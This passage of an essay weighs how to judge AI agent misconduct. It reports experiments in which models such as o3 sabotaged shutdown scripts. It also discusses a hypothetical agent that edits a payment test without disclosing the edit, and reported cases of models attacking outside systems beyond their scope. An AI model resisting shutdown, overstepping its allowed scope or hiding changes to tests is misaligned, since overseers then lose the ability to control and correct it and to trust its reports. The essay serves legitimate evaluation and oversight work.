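In 2025 two research groups used such comparisons to argue about why models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, for example by rewriting the shutdown script.

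Three OpenAI models still prevented the shutdown in some runs when Palisade explicitly told them to allow it. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs, even though the instruction applied whether or not the task was finished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the shutdown in every run that included this instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. They built a similar environment, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions, and counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure.

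| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini's reasoning offered some support for this conclusion. In 89% of the runs where it received the advance warning and didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

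Palisade had also tried clearer wording, including a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but didn't disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. Palisade also found that sabotage became more common when the instruction was moved from the user's message to the developer's, and that telling models they would "never run again" increased it in every model tested. The last result seems to conflict with the final row of the table, but Gemini had a much clearer order of priorities there.

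The two groups disagreed less about motive than it first appeared. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, summarises Palisade's finding as models sometimes bypassing a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. A member of Palisade later wrote that the group had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive and agreed with Nanda that a push to complete the task explained much of it. The groups still disagreed about whether clear instructions reliably remove the behaviour, and the instructions failed to do so for some models and wordings.

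*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports a prediction that future systems will do so catastrophically. It adds that most of the results for twelve other models in Palisade's experiments could count as evidence against widespread resistance. An accuser that cites only o3's 79 runs would omit those results and give a very different impression.

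The method can fail to distinguish an honest agent from an opportunistic one. Suppose the payment-test agent never edits a test when the owner forbids it. Both an honest agent that had taken the original request as permission and an opportunistic agent that exploits any gap in its instructions would behave this way. Asking the agent to list the files it changed distinguishes them better, because only the opportunistic agent has a reason to leave something out.

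### From a rate to a single act

Even a well-measured rate describes what a model tends to do, while a charge usually concerns what it did once. In the original run, for example, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A judge who had only that rate would have wrongly predicted that the attack continued in the original run.

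The rate does change how much credit the model deserves for stopping, since the decision may have been lucky. But this depends on what the model would have done later. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

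Motives can also differ between runs with the same outcome. If the payment-test agent edits the test in 60 of 100 re-runs, it may be trusting the comment in some of them and taking a shortcut in others. The judge can use the proportion of each motive as a starting estimate, but still needs evidence from the original run, such as the agent opening the comment at event 187, to decide which motive applied there.

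Re-runs are better suited to questions about policy. An owner deciding whether to use this agent again needs to know how often it will edit tests without disclosing it, not the motive behind event 212. A hundred re-runs are better evidence of that frequency than the one run in dispute.

### Judging the conduct alone

Since intent is so hard to establish, a judge could stop considering it, as the law does for some offences. A driver can be guilty of speeding without having meant to speed. The shop could adopt a rule that every agent must report any test it changes. Event 398 would break that rule, and an anchored claim would prove it. A plausible explanation wouldn't clear the accused, the accuser wouldn't need to speculate, and nobody would have to decide whether a language model has intentions in the human sense.

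A judge can assess conduct in light of the circumstances, as courts do when they decide whether someone was negligent by comparing them with a reasonable person. Anthropic made a similar judgment about Mythos 5. It called the model's assessment of its situation negligent because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan included steps, such as searching for cryptocurrency, that were unlikely to be part of the exercise. A judge can reach that conclusion from the tool-call log without deciding what the model believed.

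The objection is that the right response depends on whether the act was a mistake or deliberate. If the payment-test agent misunderstood the request, a clearer instruction will fix the problem. If it was hiding a failure, the owner has to recheck its earlier work, and a new rule may only change what it hides. Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, and its examples include hiding a code change. Accidentally failing to report the same change wouldn't meet that definition.

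Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) addresses the related question of whether models that fail are systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. It measures this by running a model repeatedly and calculating how much of its error comes from variation between runs. If, in nearly every re-run, the payment-test agent edited the test and didn't mention the edit, its failure would be systematic. If it edited the test in some runs, deleted it in others and broke the rounding code in the rest, the failure would look more like confusion. But a systematic failure can still be innocent, because a model may misread the same comment the same way every time.

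Anthropic's three main break-ins partly support the objection. All involved attacks on outside systems, but the re-runs pointed to different remedies. Clues about authorisation made Opus 4.7 less likely to attack. Once the research model had a way to report a broken environment without penalty, it abandoned its task within four turns of losing its target in every re-run. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder of its scope just after receiving it, but the effect faded within three turns, so a single instruction at the start of a long run would be a weak safeguard. A judge who looked only at the conduct would have missed these differences.

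But Anthropic found them by changing the situation and counting what the models did, without first establishing what the models intended. An owner choosing a remedy can often predict what would change the behaviour without knowing the motive. Motive does matter when the charge is deliberate concealment, because an agent that hides one edit on purpose gives the owner a reason to distrust its other reports.

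In the payment-test case, the owner could rule that the report was inadequate, since a competent programmer would have mentioned changing the expected total, but find concealment "not shown". They could then require every future report to list changed tests and check the first few lists against the files. If the agent omits an edited test despite clear orders to list them all, an innocent explanation will be much harder to believe.
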